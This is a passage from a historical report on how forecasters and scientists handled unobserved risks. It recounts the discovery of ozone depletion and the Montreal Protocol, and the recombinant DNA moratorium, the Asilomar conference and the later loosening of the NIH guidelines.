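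As the plane crossed into the vortex, chlorine monoxide rose to more than 100 times its usual level. On the 23 August flight, ozone was still almost the same inside the vortex as outside. By 16 September, it was dropping by more than half as the plane entered, and even small changes in chlorine monoxide coincided with opposite changes in ozone.

The scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the vortex before the ozone fell. Flights in September alone would have left open the possibility that the air contained much chlorine monoxide and little ozone for unrelated reasons. The measured amounts were also high enough, with some contribution from bromine, to account for the speed of the loss. Other instruments found little nitrous oxide, which becomes rarer with height, so the air had sunk from above rather than risen from below.

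### What governments knew when they acted

On 16 September 1987, the day of that flight, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. They had not seen the results.

| Date | State of the evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| March 1978 | Theory, laboratory rates and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, but no visible loss | US ban on most CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | Global forecast down to 2–4%, Halley Bay figures not yet published | Vienna Convention: countries agree to cooperate on research, with no limits on CFCs |
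| September 1987 | Hole confirmed, cause still in dispute | Montreal Protocol: CFCs to fall by half by 1998 |
| June 1990 | Chlorine confirmed as the cause, and ozone falling over northern countries too | London: CFCs to end by 2000 |
| November 1992 | More losses outside Antarctica | Copenhagen: CFCs to end by 1996 in rich countries |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators left the ozone hole out of their case because nobody could yet explain it. They relied on the models, which still forecast only moderate ozone losses, but much larger ones if CFC production kept growing. Even so, the hole surely made it easier to agree on a treaty.

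Halving CFC production would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In the late 1980s the amount of CFC-12, one of the main gases, was growing by about 4% a year, even though sunlight destroyed about 1% of it each year. Annual releases were therefore about 5% of the amount already in the air. To stop the growth, they had to fall by four-fifths, to about 1%.

But the negotiators had written the treaty so that governments could correct it. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science, and they could tighten limits on gases already covered without a new round of ratification. This is close to what Collingridge advised. The approach worked partly because the first version, despite its faults, set up the meetings, reporting and expert panels that later versions used.

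In March 1988, a panel of more than 100 scientists that had reviewed the world's ozone records reported that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7–3% between 1969 and 1986. The panel had removed the effects of known natural cycles and corrected for faulty instruments. Ozone was now declining over populated regions as well as Antarctica, and the northern loss was already larger than the models could explain.

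### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont spent about $15 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, then wound the work down around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. By then its chemists had found plausible candidates, such as hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so don't attack ozone the way CFCs do. But the substitutes were more expensive to make, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap.

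In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFCs. That year it had said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It still opposed a complete ban, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The scientists' panel reported eleven days later, and on 24 March the company said it would stop making CFCs.

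People disagree about how much DuPont's changes of position were due to science and how much to business interests. DuPont had reason to prefer a treaty to American rules that would not have applied to its European competitors, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. But its last change came within days of the new evidence and matched what the company had promised in the 1970s. Both motives probably contributed. Having substitutes available also made it much easier for governments to move from the 50% cut agreed in 1987 to the complete phase-out agreed in 1990.

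The substitute research was direct work, and for several years it looked like a waste. It later saved time, although the companies still had to spend years on toxicity tests and new factories. They could perhaps have moved faster if they had kept even a small programme going through the early 1980s.

HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments added them to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

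### The world without the treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of CFCs and similar gases kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Sunburning radiation in the northern summer more than doubled by 2060.

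The decline was abrupt in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. The changed circulation had cooled the air there enough to start the surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. A model from 1984 would not have shown this collapse because it lacked those reactions.

These figures assume that nobody reacts, which isn't a realistic alternative to the treaty. At 3% growth a year, production increases about tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and governments would surely have noticed a spreading ozone hole and acted well before then. UNIAN's *Озоновий шар відновлюється* (2025) reports a stronger claim from Laura Revell, an atmospheric scientist in New Zealand, that emissions at the pace of the 1970s and 1980s would have almost destroyed the ozone layer by the middle of this century. If "pace" means constant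 emissions, her claim goes well beyond the Academy's estimates and Newman's simulation. It is more plausible if she meant continued growth.

Martin Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have formed over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. These results are less dramatic than projections for later dates, but they are better evidence of what the treaty achieved because they depend less on assumptions about what people would have done decades later.

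CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and the extra ultraviolet light from ozone loss stunts plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* that, without the treaty, these two effects would have added about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100, most of it from the gases themselves. In 1974 the debate was about skin cancer, and hardly anyone considered the climate benefit of limiting CFCs.

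### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The size of the hole in any one year is poor evidence either way, as 2025 and 2026 show. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, NOAA reported that November.

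The average area of the ozone hole over the peak weeks grew by a third between 2025 and 2026, from the 18.7 million square kilometres given in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) to 25 million. The amount of chlorine hardly changed in that time. The hole grew because the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026 and kept a larger area cold. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The change in weather over one year therefore affected the hole's area more than the treaty has since 2000.

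The chemicals themselves provide better evidence. Their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole, according to Stephen Montzka of NOAA, quoted by IT-Online. In 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues reported the first clear signs of healing. They looked at September, when the size of the hole depends more on chlorine and less on weather. In 2025 Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues compared the pattern of ozone changes by month and height with what models predict from falling chlorine. They concluded with 95% confidence that the recovery was due to the decline in the chemicals.

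Newman also counts the hole's trend toward forming later in the year as a sign of healing. The 2025 season doesn't fit this trend very well, since WMO says the hole started relatively early and the rate of ozone loss peaked much earlier than in previous years.

The last complete UN scientific assessment, published in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stayed in place, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its subjects include proposals to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. These particles would provide more surfaces for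 chlorine reactions, a risk nobody in the 1970s would have known to worry about.

Recovery may come later than 2066. The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that emissions differ sharply from that assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) says that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

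Someone also has to keep checking that countries follow the treaty. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances, but its account of the November 2026 meeting describes gaps in the monitoring network, especially in the global South. Governments agreed the gaps were important but could not agree on how to fill them.

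### In what sense were the forecasters right?

Molina and Rowland were right that the ozone layer was at risk and that CFCs were the source. Their original mechanism also operates at the altitude they predicted. Ozone at about 40 kilometres fell by roughly 6% a decade until the mid-1990s and has been recovering since. Their early work also led to the controls on CFCs, so it counts as vindicated.

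The 1974 forecast was much less successful at predicting the damage. The worst losses came at half the expected altitude, in a place that nobody had singled out, and decades before a slow global decline would have become obvious. The lead time was eleven years if measured to the first published report of ozone loss, but only about six if the hole began to form around 1980.

Average ozone over the northern mid-latitudes is now 2% below its level in 1964–1980, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026). This matches the Academy's last estimate, a loss of 2–4%, only by coincidence. The Academy was describing a century or more of steady CFC releases. The actual loss came from a few decades of releases, and surface reactions that the Academy's models did not include caused most of it.

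Leaving out those reactions made supersonic aircraft look more dangerous than they were and CFCs look less dangerous. Because these errors went in opposite directions, nobody in 1980 could have corrected for the unknown chemistry by adding a safety margin to every forecast or by discounting them all.

Cutting CFCs worked anyway because it reduced the source of the chlorine. Fewer CFCs mean less chlorine both at 40 kilometres over Europe and in the clouds over Antarctica, so governments did not need to know which mattered more. A remedy aimed at the predicted mechanism, such as replacing ozone at 40 kilometres, would have protected the wrong part of the atmosphere.

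The timing was also partly lucky. Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the chemical industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants and propellants, he argued, an ozone hole might have appeared everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

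## 1971–1976: recombinant DNA, the moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists worried about recombinant DNA before most of the organisms they feared existed, and they were the people about to make them. CFCs, by contrast, had been escaping into the air for decades before anyone suspected them of harm.

DNA is the molecule that carries an organism's genes. Natural barriers normally keep unrelated species from exchanging it, although biologists understood these barriers poorly at the time, as Cohen explains in *The Manipulation of Genes*. Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources joined in a laboratory. If a biologist puts it into a bacterium, the bacterium can copy it every time it divides, so one altered cell soon becomes billions. This promised a way to study the genes of complicated animals one at a time, and perhaps to make medicines such as insulin in bacteria.

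### Berg's experiment and Pollack's telephone call

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, also hoped to copy the virus's DNA inside the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Biologists knew *E. coli* better than almost any other organism, but it naturally lives in the human gut.

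Mertz described the plan in June 1971 during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of her teachers, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack pointed out that SV40 makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and that Berg meant to put its genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". If the altered bacteria escaped and spread from person to person, they might expose people to those genes from inside the gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

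For anyone to get cancer this way, the bacteria would have to escape, survive competition from the bacteria already in the gut, and pass the viral DNA into human cells. The DNA would then have to have the same effect there as in a dish. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was.

The call annoyed Berg at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought. Some felt that people should not cross a certain line in altering genes until they knew more. In the autumn he told his co-workers to postpone putting the viral DNA into *E. coli*. They joined it to other DNA in a test tube but went no further. The delay became indefinite in 1972, partly because one of the co-workers took a job in Michigan.

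Berg also organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, which took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists attended and found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans. They knew that SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine and that several million people had received it without any apparent change in cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus, but it did not show whether gut bacteria that kept copying the virus's genes would be safe.

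One speaker said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in order to control cancer. James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept this so easily, because the people who died might have no connection to the research. Two years later, Watson was the best-known opponent of restrictions.

### From the Gordon Conference to the moratorium

In 1971 only a few expert laboratories could join DNA from different organisms. The next year researchers in California discovered an enzyme that made it much easier. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. Boyer described the results in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience exclaimed that researchers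 could now combine any DNA.

That afternoon Edward Ziff and a colleague from Cambridge, England, asked the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the problem. A smaller majority voted to publish the request. When The Spectator (1973) reported the warning that October, Ziff described the risks as hypothetical. He added that the human body has defences against foreign DNA, but that nobody had tested them against this kind.

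The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. He and six others met for a single day in April 1974, and one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they did so, in a letter that Watson, Cohen and Boyer also signed. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

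- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to other DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in viruses.

They also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international conference. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that they might be delaying valuable work.

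People usually call this the moratorium, but in the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg objects that the committee never asked for a general halt, because nobody could claim that every experiment was dangerous. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with a 1939 appeal in which a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The biologists went further by asking colleagues to stop doing some experiments, not just to stop publishing the results.

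Some scientists complied grudgingly. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained in *Nature* that the committee had written too pompously. The version printed there was missing a word and seemed to ban research he had been doing for years. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama thought the restrictions were too loose in places, so he stopped some of his own experiments and sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum to other biologists.

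### Matching the precautions to the risk

The conference the committee had called for met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 American scientists attended, along with about 60 from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists were admitted on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He also asked them to leave aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

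They could not settle the matter with a worst-case calculation like LA-602, which gave a safe result even on pessimistic assumptions. A biologist who assumed that every altered bacterium would escape, spread and cause disease would have predicted an epidemic. Better estimates required data, and Fredrickson points out that the data would eventually come from the same experiments people feared.

The organisers therefore looked for a way to let most of the work continue while the risk was still unknown. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that scientists plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the level below.

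| Estimated risk | Physical precautions | Weakened organisms? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | No |
| Low | No sucking of liquids into tubes by mouth, entry for staff only, enclosed cabinets for work that makes a spray | As soon as they become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters, and lower air pressure inside the room so that air leaks in and not out | Yes |
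| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste | Yes, after rigorous tests |

An experiment's level depended on how new the combination was and how likely it was to affect people. If two kinds of bacteria already exchange genes in nature, joining their DNA needed only minimal precautions. DNA from mammals and birds needed the moderate level, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect humans. Most DNA from cold-blooded animals needed only the low level. These assignments were guesses, and the organisers called them interim.

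The last column of the table was the conference's most original contribution, although the idea was not completely new. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on designing organisms that could not live outside the laboratory, which he called biological containment. A microbiologist can, for example, disable a gene so that a bacterium depends on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies, and it should starve if it goes down the drain. Scientists could also choose carrier DNA that doesn't easily pass from one bacterium to another. Some participants were so taken with the idea that they stayed up that night and had a design for a safer carrier on paper by morning.

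Weakened organisms are useful because they fail for different reasons than a laboratory does. Suppose bacteria escape in one experiment out of 100, and a weakened strain survives one escape out of 10,000. If the two are independent, bacteria escape and survive once in a million experiments. A careless technician makes an escape more likely but does not make the bacteria hardier. The organisers thought the right organisms could improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", but they insisted that scientists test a weakened strain rigorously before relying on it.

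The participants at Asilomar thought some experiments were too dangerous even with the best precautions then available, and asked scientists to defer them. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with genes for toxins, and growing cultures of more than ten litres if the altered organisms could make something harmful.

### What the opponents said

On the second day Watson called for an end to the moratorium, without the kind of detailed restrictions one working group had just proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. A partial answer was that Anderson and another British scientist had brought experimental evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. The working group had considered such evidence too, but its report was so long that the participants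 had little time to absorb it.

Watson was also thinking about the drawbacks of waiting. He later recalled that he could not see when he would be able to start his experiments, and that he spent a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science.

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, feared that the group's recommendations would become law. Scientists could loosen their own guidelines as soon as they learned more, but they would need a legislature to change a law. The organisers also feared legislation, but they thought it was more likely if the scientists did nothing. Brenner warned repeatedly that the public would then think the scientists selfish and the government would step in.

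Cohen objected mainly to how the conference reached its decisions. On the last morning he protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. He later described an "almost religious fervor" in which people who disagreed were afraid to say so, and Boyer called the week disgusting.

Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, had sent Berg a more scientific objection the previous September. He argued that gut bacteria have always picked up stray DNA, so if the new combinations gave a microbe any advantage, natural selection would already have made them common. He concluded that anything that escaped should die out and that only laboratory workers were at risk. This is a strong argument against a lasting epidemic, but it depends on the same combinations having already occurred in nature, and in 1975 nobody knew how often genes crossed between distant species. A microbe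 can also make many people ill before it dies out.

Anderson made the simpler complaint that the working group had too little experience with organisms that can cause epidemics. When he asked members who had such experience to raise their hands, they admitted the lack, rather sheepishly. This was a real weakness of the conference. The organisers conceded in their statement that the people who made recombinant DNA did not usually study how bacteria infect people or survive in the wild, and they asked for joint research with those who did.

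They generally replied that ignorance was the reason for caution, and that precautions should start strict and be relaxed as evidence arrived. Brenner asked whether anybody believed that the work carried absolutely no hazard. That was a good answer to anyone who wanted no rules, but it was little help in choosing rules, since almost everything carries some hazard.

A few people thought the organisers were not cautious enough. The working group on viruses wanted to resume most experiments under the National Cancer Institute's existing guidelines for tumour viruses, but one member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, wrote a minority report asking the others to wait until weakened carriers were ready. The next day the group accepted the need for biological containment. Science for the People, an activist group that included working geneticists, asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until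 the public had a part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

### The lawyers' evening

On the last evening the participants heard from a panel of lawyers. One of them, Roger Dworkin, had written to Berg asking to speak. He described what might happen in court if recombinant DNA injured someone, and suggested in passing that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Berg recalled in an interview for Grace's history *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that several scientists "blanched". He thought the session had changed the outcome, because people who had been ready to carry on as before now agreed they had to recommend something.

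Dworkin also offered them some encouragement. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes him as saying that the law has tended to respect expert groups that regulate themselves. He said physicians had refused to testify against one another and were now facing the consequences in court.

The organisers worked through the night on a draft statement. They hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner asked for one on the sentence saying that work should continue with safeguards. That sentence passed overwhelmingly. Just before lunch, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen.

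It is hard to know how much agreement this vote showed. The participants voted in public and in a hurry, the morning after hearing that they might be sued. Some were probably more convinced that they needed rules than that these were the right ones.

Fear of outside control probably affected which rules the scientists would consider, though that does not make the rules wrong. It gave them a reason to adopt some precautions quickly, but not to stop the research. Grace also reports that Berg, Watson and Singer noticed colleagues who thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if they had threatened his own work. Grace thinks the scientists could probably have taken stronger precautions if the dangers had looked somewhat greater, but she finds it unclear whether they would have halted a large part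 of their field if it had looked seriously risky.

On 28 February, the day after the conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. In 1976 the NIH replaced them with full guidelines. These were not law, but the NIH paid for most American biological research and could withdraw its grants from an institution that broke the rules. Companies did not depend on the grants, but according to Baltimore they followed the guidelines anyway.

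### How far ahead did they look?

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. One of her questions was whether the scientists had acted at least fifteen years before they expected the danger. She concludes that they probably had not, though she describes the evidence as weak.

The technology advanced too quickly for them to do so. Baltimore told her that the efficient methods surprised him completely and that he did not know of anyone who had predicted them. He also said the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered some discussion of the more distant future, but it was about benefits such as better crops and gene therapy. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not at the conference but entered the field at about that time, did not think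 the participants had worried much about later decades.

These are memories from forty years later, but documents from the 1970s are consistent with them. The organisers described even the experiments they considered too dangerous to attempt as "feasible". The statement does mention serious problems that might arise "in the longer term" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but such use was not very far off either, since human insulin from altered bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980. The organisers chose this focus deliberately. Berg later wrote that they had expected others to deal with the remaining issues as those became "imminent and estimable".

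By this report's definition, the lead time for Berg's own experiment was at most about a year, because the next step was to put the viral DNA into bacteria. The wider technology had almost no lead time, because Boyer and Cohen had already put new combinations of resistance genes into *E. coli* when scientists at the Gordon Conference raised the alarm. Thirteen more months passed before the call for a moratorium, and in that time scientists also put toad DNA into bacteria. The moratorium then gave the participants seven months to prepare for a danger that, if it was real, had already partly arrived.

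The scientists behind Asilomar therefore responded quickly to a near-term danger, and most of what made their response possible would be missing for a danger decades away. They could name the experiments that worried them and knew who was planning them. Those researchers worked in a small field, many of them knew one another, and they could remove the immediate risk by postponing the experiments for a few months. A laboratory cannot postpone an experiment that no one has thought of yet. The case shows that scientists can agree on burdensome precautions against a harm nobody has observed, but it provides little evidence either way about whether they could have done useful work twenty years earlier.

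Some older work on other dangers was general enough to be useful for recombinant DNA as well. The National Cancer Institute had guidelines for tumour viruses, and engineers had designed high-security laboratories for natural diseases.

The organisers' list of unknowns also suggests what a biologist could usefully have studied in 1960. They wrote that little was known about how well laboratory strains of bacteria survive in the outside world. Scientists could have investigated this with ordinary bacteria long before recombinant DNA methods existed.

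## After 1976: what became of the feared recombinant organisms

The NIH's 1976 rules were based largely on informed guesses. Over the next three years, biologists tested two of the fears behind them. One was that a foreign gene might make the usual laboratory bacterium cause an epidemic. The other was that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus might infect anyone who swallowed them.

### Could the laboratory strain cause an epidemic?

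*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that about 80% of recombinant DNA experiments used a single strain of *E. coli*, K-12. The strain came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. In June 1977, experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot) reports their consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen.

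To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, cling to the bowel, compete with the bacteria already there, injure its host and reach the next person. These abilities depend on many genes working together, and K-12 had lost some of them during its decades in the laboratory. A typical experiment added at most one gene to the thousands K-12 already had. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. Even when researchers gave it genes from disease-causing bacteria, it did not cause disease.

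This was a strong argument about K-12 itself, but it didn't cover everything people had worried about. K-12 might pass its new DNA to a hardier strain in the gut, although experiments suggested this would be rare. An otherwise harmless bacterium that made a powerful toxin could also poison the person who swallowed it without starting an epidemic.

By late 1977 some of the scientists who had called for the moratorium thought their original fears had been exaggerated. They pointed out that more than 250 investigations had produced no sign of harm, and that altered bacteria competed poorly with ordinary ones. They were also trying to stop Congress from regulating their work. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, though none reached the floor of either house. The scientists had a motive for changing their minds, but they also had better evidence than in 1974.

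### Giving tumour-virus DNA to mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led the most direct test of Pollack's fear. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, much as SV40 does in hamsters. In a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, their group put polyoma DNA into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice and checked the animals for signs of infection. This was close to the experiment Berg had postponed, but it used a virus that the researchers could safely test in its natural host.

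The researchers first needed to know whether polyoma DNA could infect a mouse without the rest of the virus. If it couldn't, they would learn nothing about the bacteria from a mouse that stayed healthy. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA did infect mice, but 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than whole virus. The typical infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Polyoma DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long, so this is roughly 18 million to 180 million molecules.

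Mice that swallowed microgram quantities of the DNA did not become infected. A microgram is 1,000 to 10,000 times the dose that infected mice when injected, so the digestive system greatly protected them. This mattered because Pollack had worried about a bacterium that lives in the gut.

Mice that swallowed live bacteria carrying the viral DNA also stayed uninfected. The bacteria had not damaged the DNA, since it became infectious again when the researchers cut it out of the carrier DNA and injected it. Some versions with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end also infected mice when injected, though far less efficiently than the virus. A mouse cell can recombine the two copies to recover one complete viral genome.

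Critics could reasonably object that these experiments covered only one virus and one kind of animal. The injections also showed that infection was possible, but only under conditions very different from an accidental swallow. Even then, the virus itself was much more dangerous than the bacteria carrying its DNA, so a laboratory that could safely handle polyoma could also safely handle the recombinant version.

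The main results appeared in 1979, four years after Asilomar. The precautions caused part of the delay, because the researchers testing whether maximum containment was necessary had to work in one of the country's few laboratories that provided it.

### The NIH relaxes its rules

The NIH published the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. Before that it held several meetings, issued a 136-page proposal, mailed it to more than 2,500 people, considered 170 responses and held a public hearing. The 1978 version added a built-in procedure for changing the guidelines, which the original lacked, and Talbot writes that the NIH then revised them about every three months.

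| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general, and none required for the least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for much of the work with K-12, and less reporting to the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other host organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

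In 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, proposed going further by making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing the penalties for breaking them. The NIH's advisory committee considered several versions of this idea, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for the alternative that kept the guidelines compulsory.

These dates partly support Lederberg's warning at Asilomar that laws would be harder to loosen than guidelines. Even without a law, almost four years passed between Asilomar and the first real relaxation. By 1995, though, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools included them in their courses.

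### Natural gene transfer and the weakened bacteria

Bernard Davis had argued before Asilomar that most of the combinations biologists feared had already arisen in nature. Later discoveries gave him considerable support. In 1977 Stanley Cohen and a colleague showed that an enzyme used to cut DNA in the laboratory could also help recombine it inside living bacteria. Other biologists found that a common soil bacterium inserts some of its own genes into plants. Berg told Grace that cells and microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time.

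This makes a recombinant organism less novel, but it doesn't make every combination safe. The soil bacterium causes tumours in plants, and antibiotic resistance has spread among disease-causing bacteria partly because they exchange genes. Davis's argument works best when the foreign gene is useless to the bacterium carrying it, and less well for antibiotic resistance, which is a large advantage in a hospital. The Berg committee therefore had good reason to single out experiments with resistance genes.

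The weakened bacteria developed after Asilomar were less reassuring. Biologists usually relied on them to starve outside the laboratory for lack of one nutrient, but ordinary *E. coli* make that nutrient and live in the same guts and sewers. When George Church and his colleagues broke open ordinary bacteria near the weakened ones, the weakened ones survived on the contents. Church had a competing method to promote, as he more or less acknowledged, but the result is plausible.

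If leftovers from other bacteria let a weakened strain survive one escape in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the precaution is a hundred times less effective. The designers also gave the strains other defects, such as sensitivity to sunlight and bile, so the loss of protection may have been smaller. Either way, the loss did no known harm, because the organisms turned out not to need such strong containment.

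### Should the scientists have known better?

Almost everyone now agrees that the ordinary experiments were safe. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of them without a documented hazard to public health. If 300 million experiments each had a one in 100 million chance of causing a noticeable outbreak, the chance of seeing no outbreak would be only about 5%. The average risk per experiment is therefore probably lower than one in 100 million, although this estimate doesn't apply to the exceptional experiments that the rules prevented or confined to special laboratories.

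So the fear that indefinitely delayed Berg's experiment was a false alarm. But the broader worry that biologists might accidentally make something dangerous had some basis. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that, while trying to make a contraceptive for mice, they had added an immune-system gene to mousepox and produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. However, they had started with a virus that already caused disease rather than a weak strain of *E. coli*.

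The people involved disagreed about whether they could have seen this in 1975. Looking back after 25 years, Berg said "we overestimated the risks, but we had no data as a basis for deciding", and he thought prudence had been sensible. He told Grace in an interview that many of his colleagues now say they should have known better. He recalled that the committee's members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none of them would say the risk was zero.

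Baltimore said that the true risk lay at the low end of what people had considered possible. He remained proud of Asilomar because he thought it right "to engage society in thinking about the problems". James Watson came to regard the whole attempt at self-regulation as a mistake. The astronomer Martin Rees, who has written about catastrophic risks, thought that the moratorium soon seemed too cautious but was not unwise while the risk was still uncertain.

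Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that a fair judgement of the conference must ignore later events, including both the absence of any disaster and the great benefits the research has brought. This is the right rule for deciding whether the scientists were reasonable, but it leaves open whether they made good use of what people already knew in 1975.

Some data on E. coli K-12 were available at Asilomar, including Anderson's evidence and the working group's calculations, so Berg's claim that there were none is too strong. The Falmouth experts reached their conclusion only 28 months later, and much of their case came from established knowledge of how gut bacteria cause disease. If the Asilomar organisers had held a meeting like Falmouth first, they could perhaps have started with milder rules for K-12.

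The risk from tumour viruses was harder to judge. Scientists could not tell from general knowledge of bacteria whether viral DNA would get out of a bacterium and into an animal's cells, and nobody had done the mouse experiments. "Should have known better" therefore seems fairer when applied to fears of a K-12 epidemic than to fears about Berg's original experiment.

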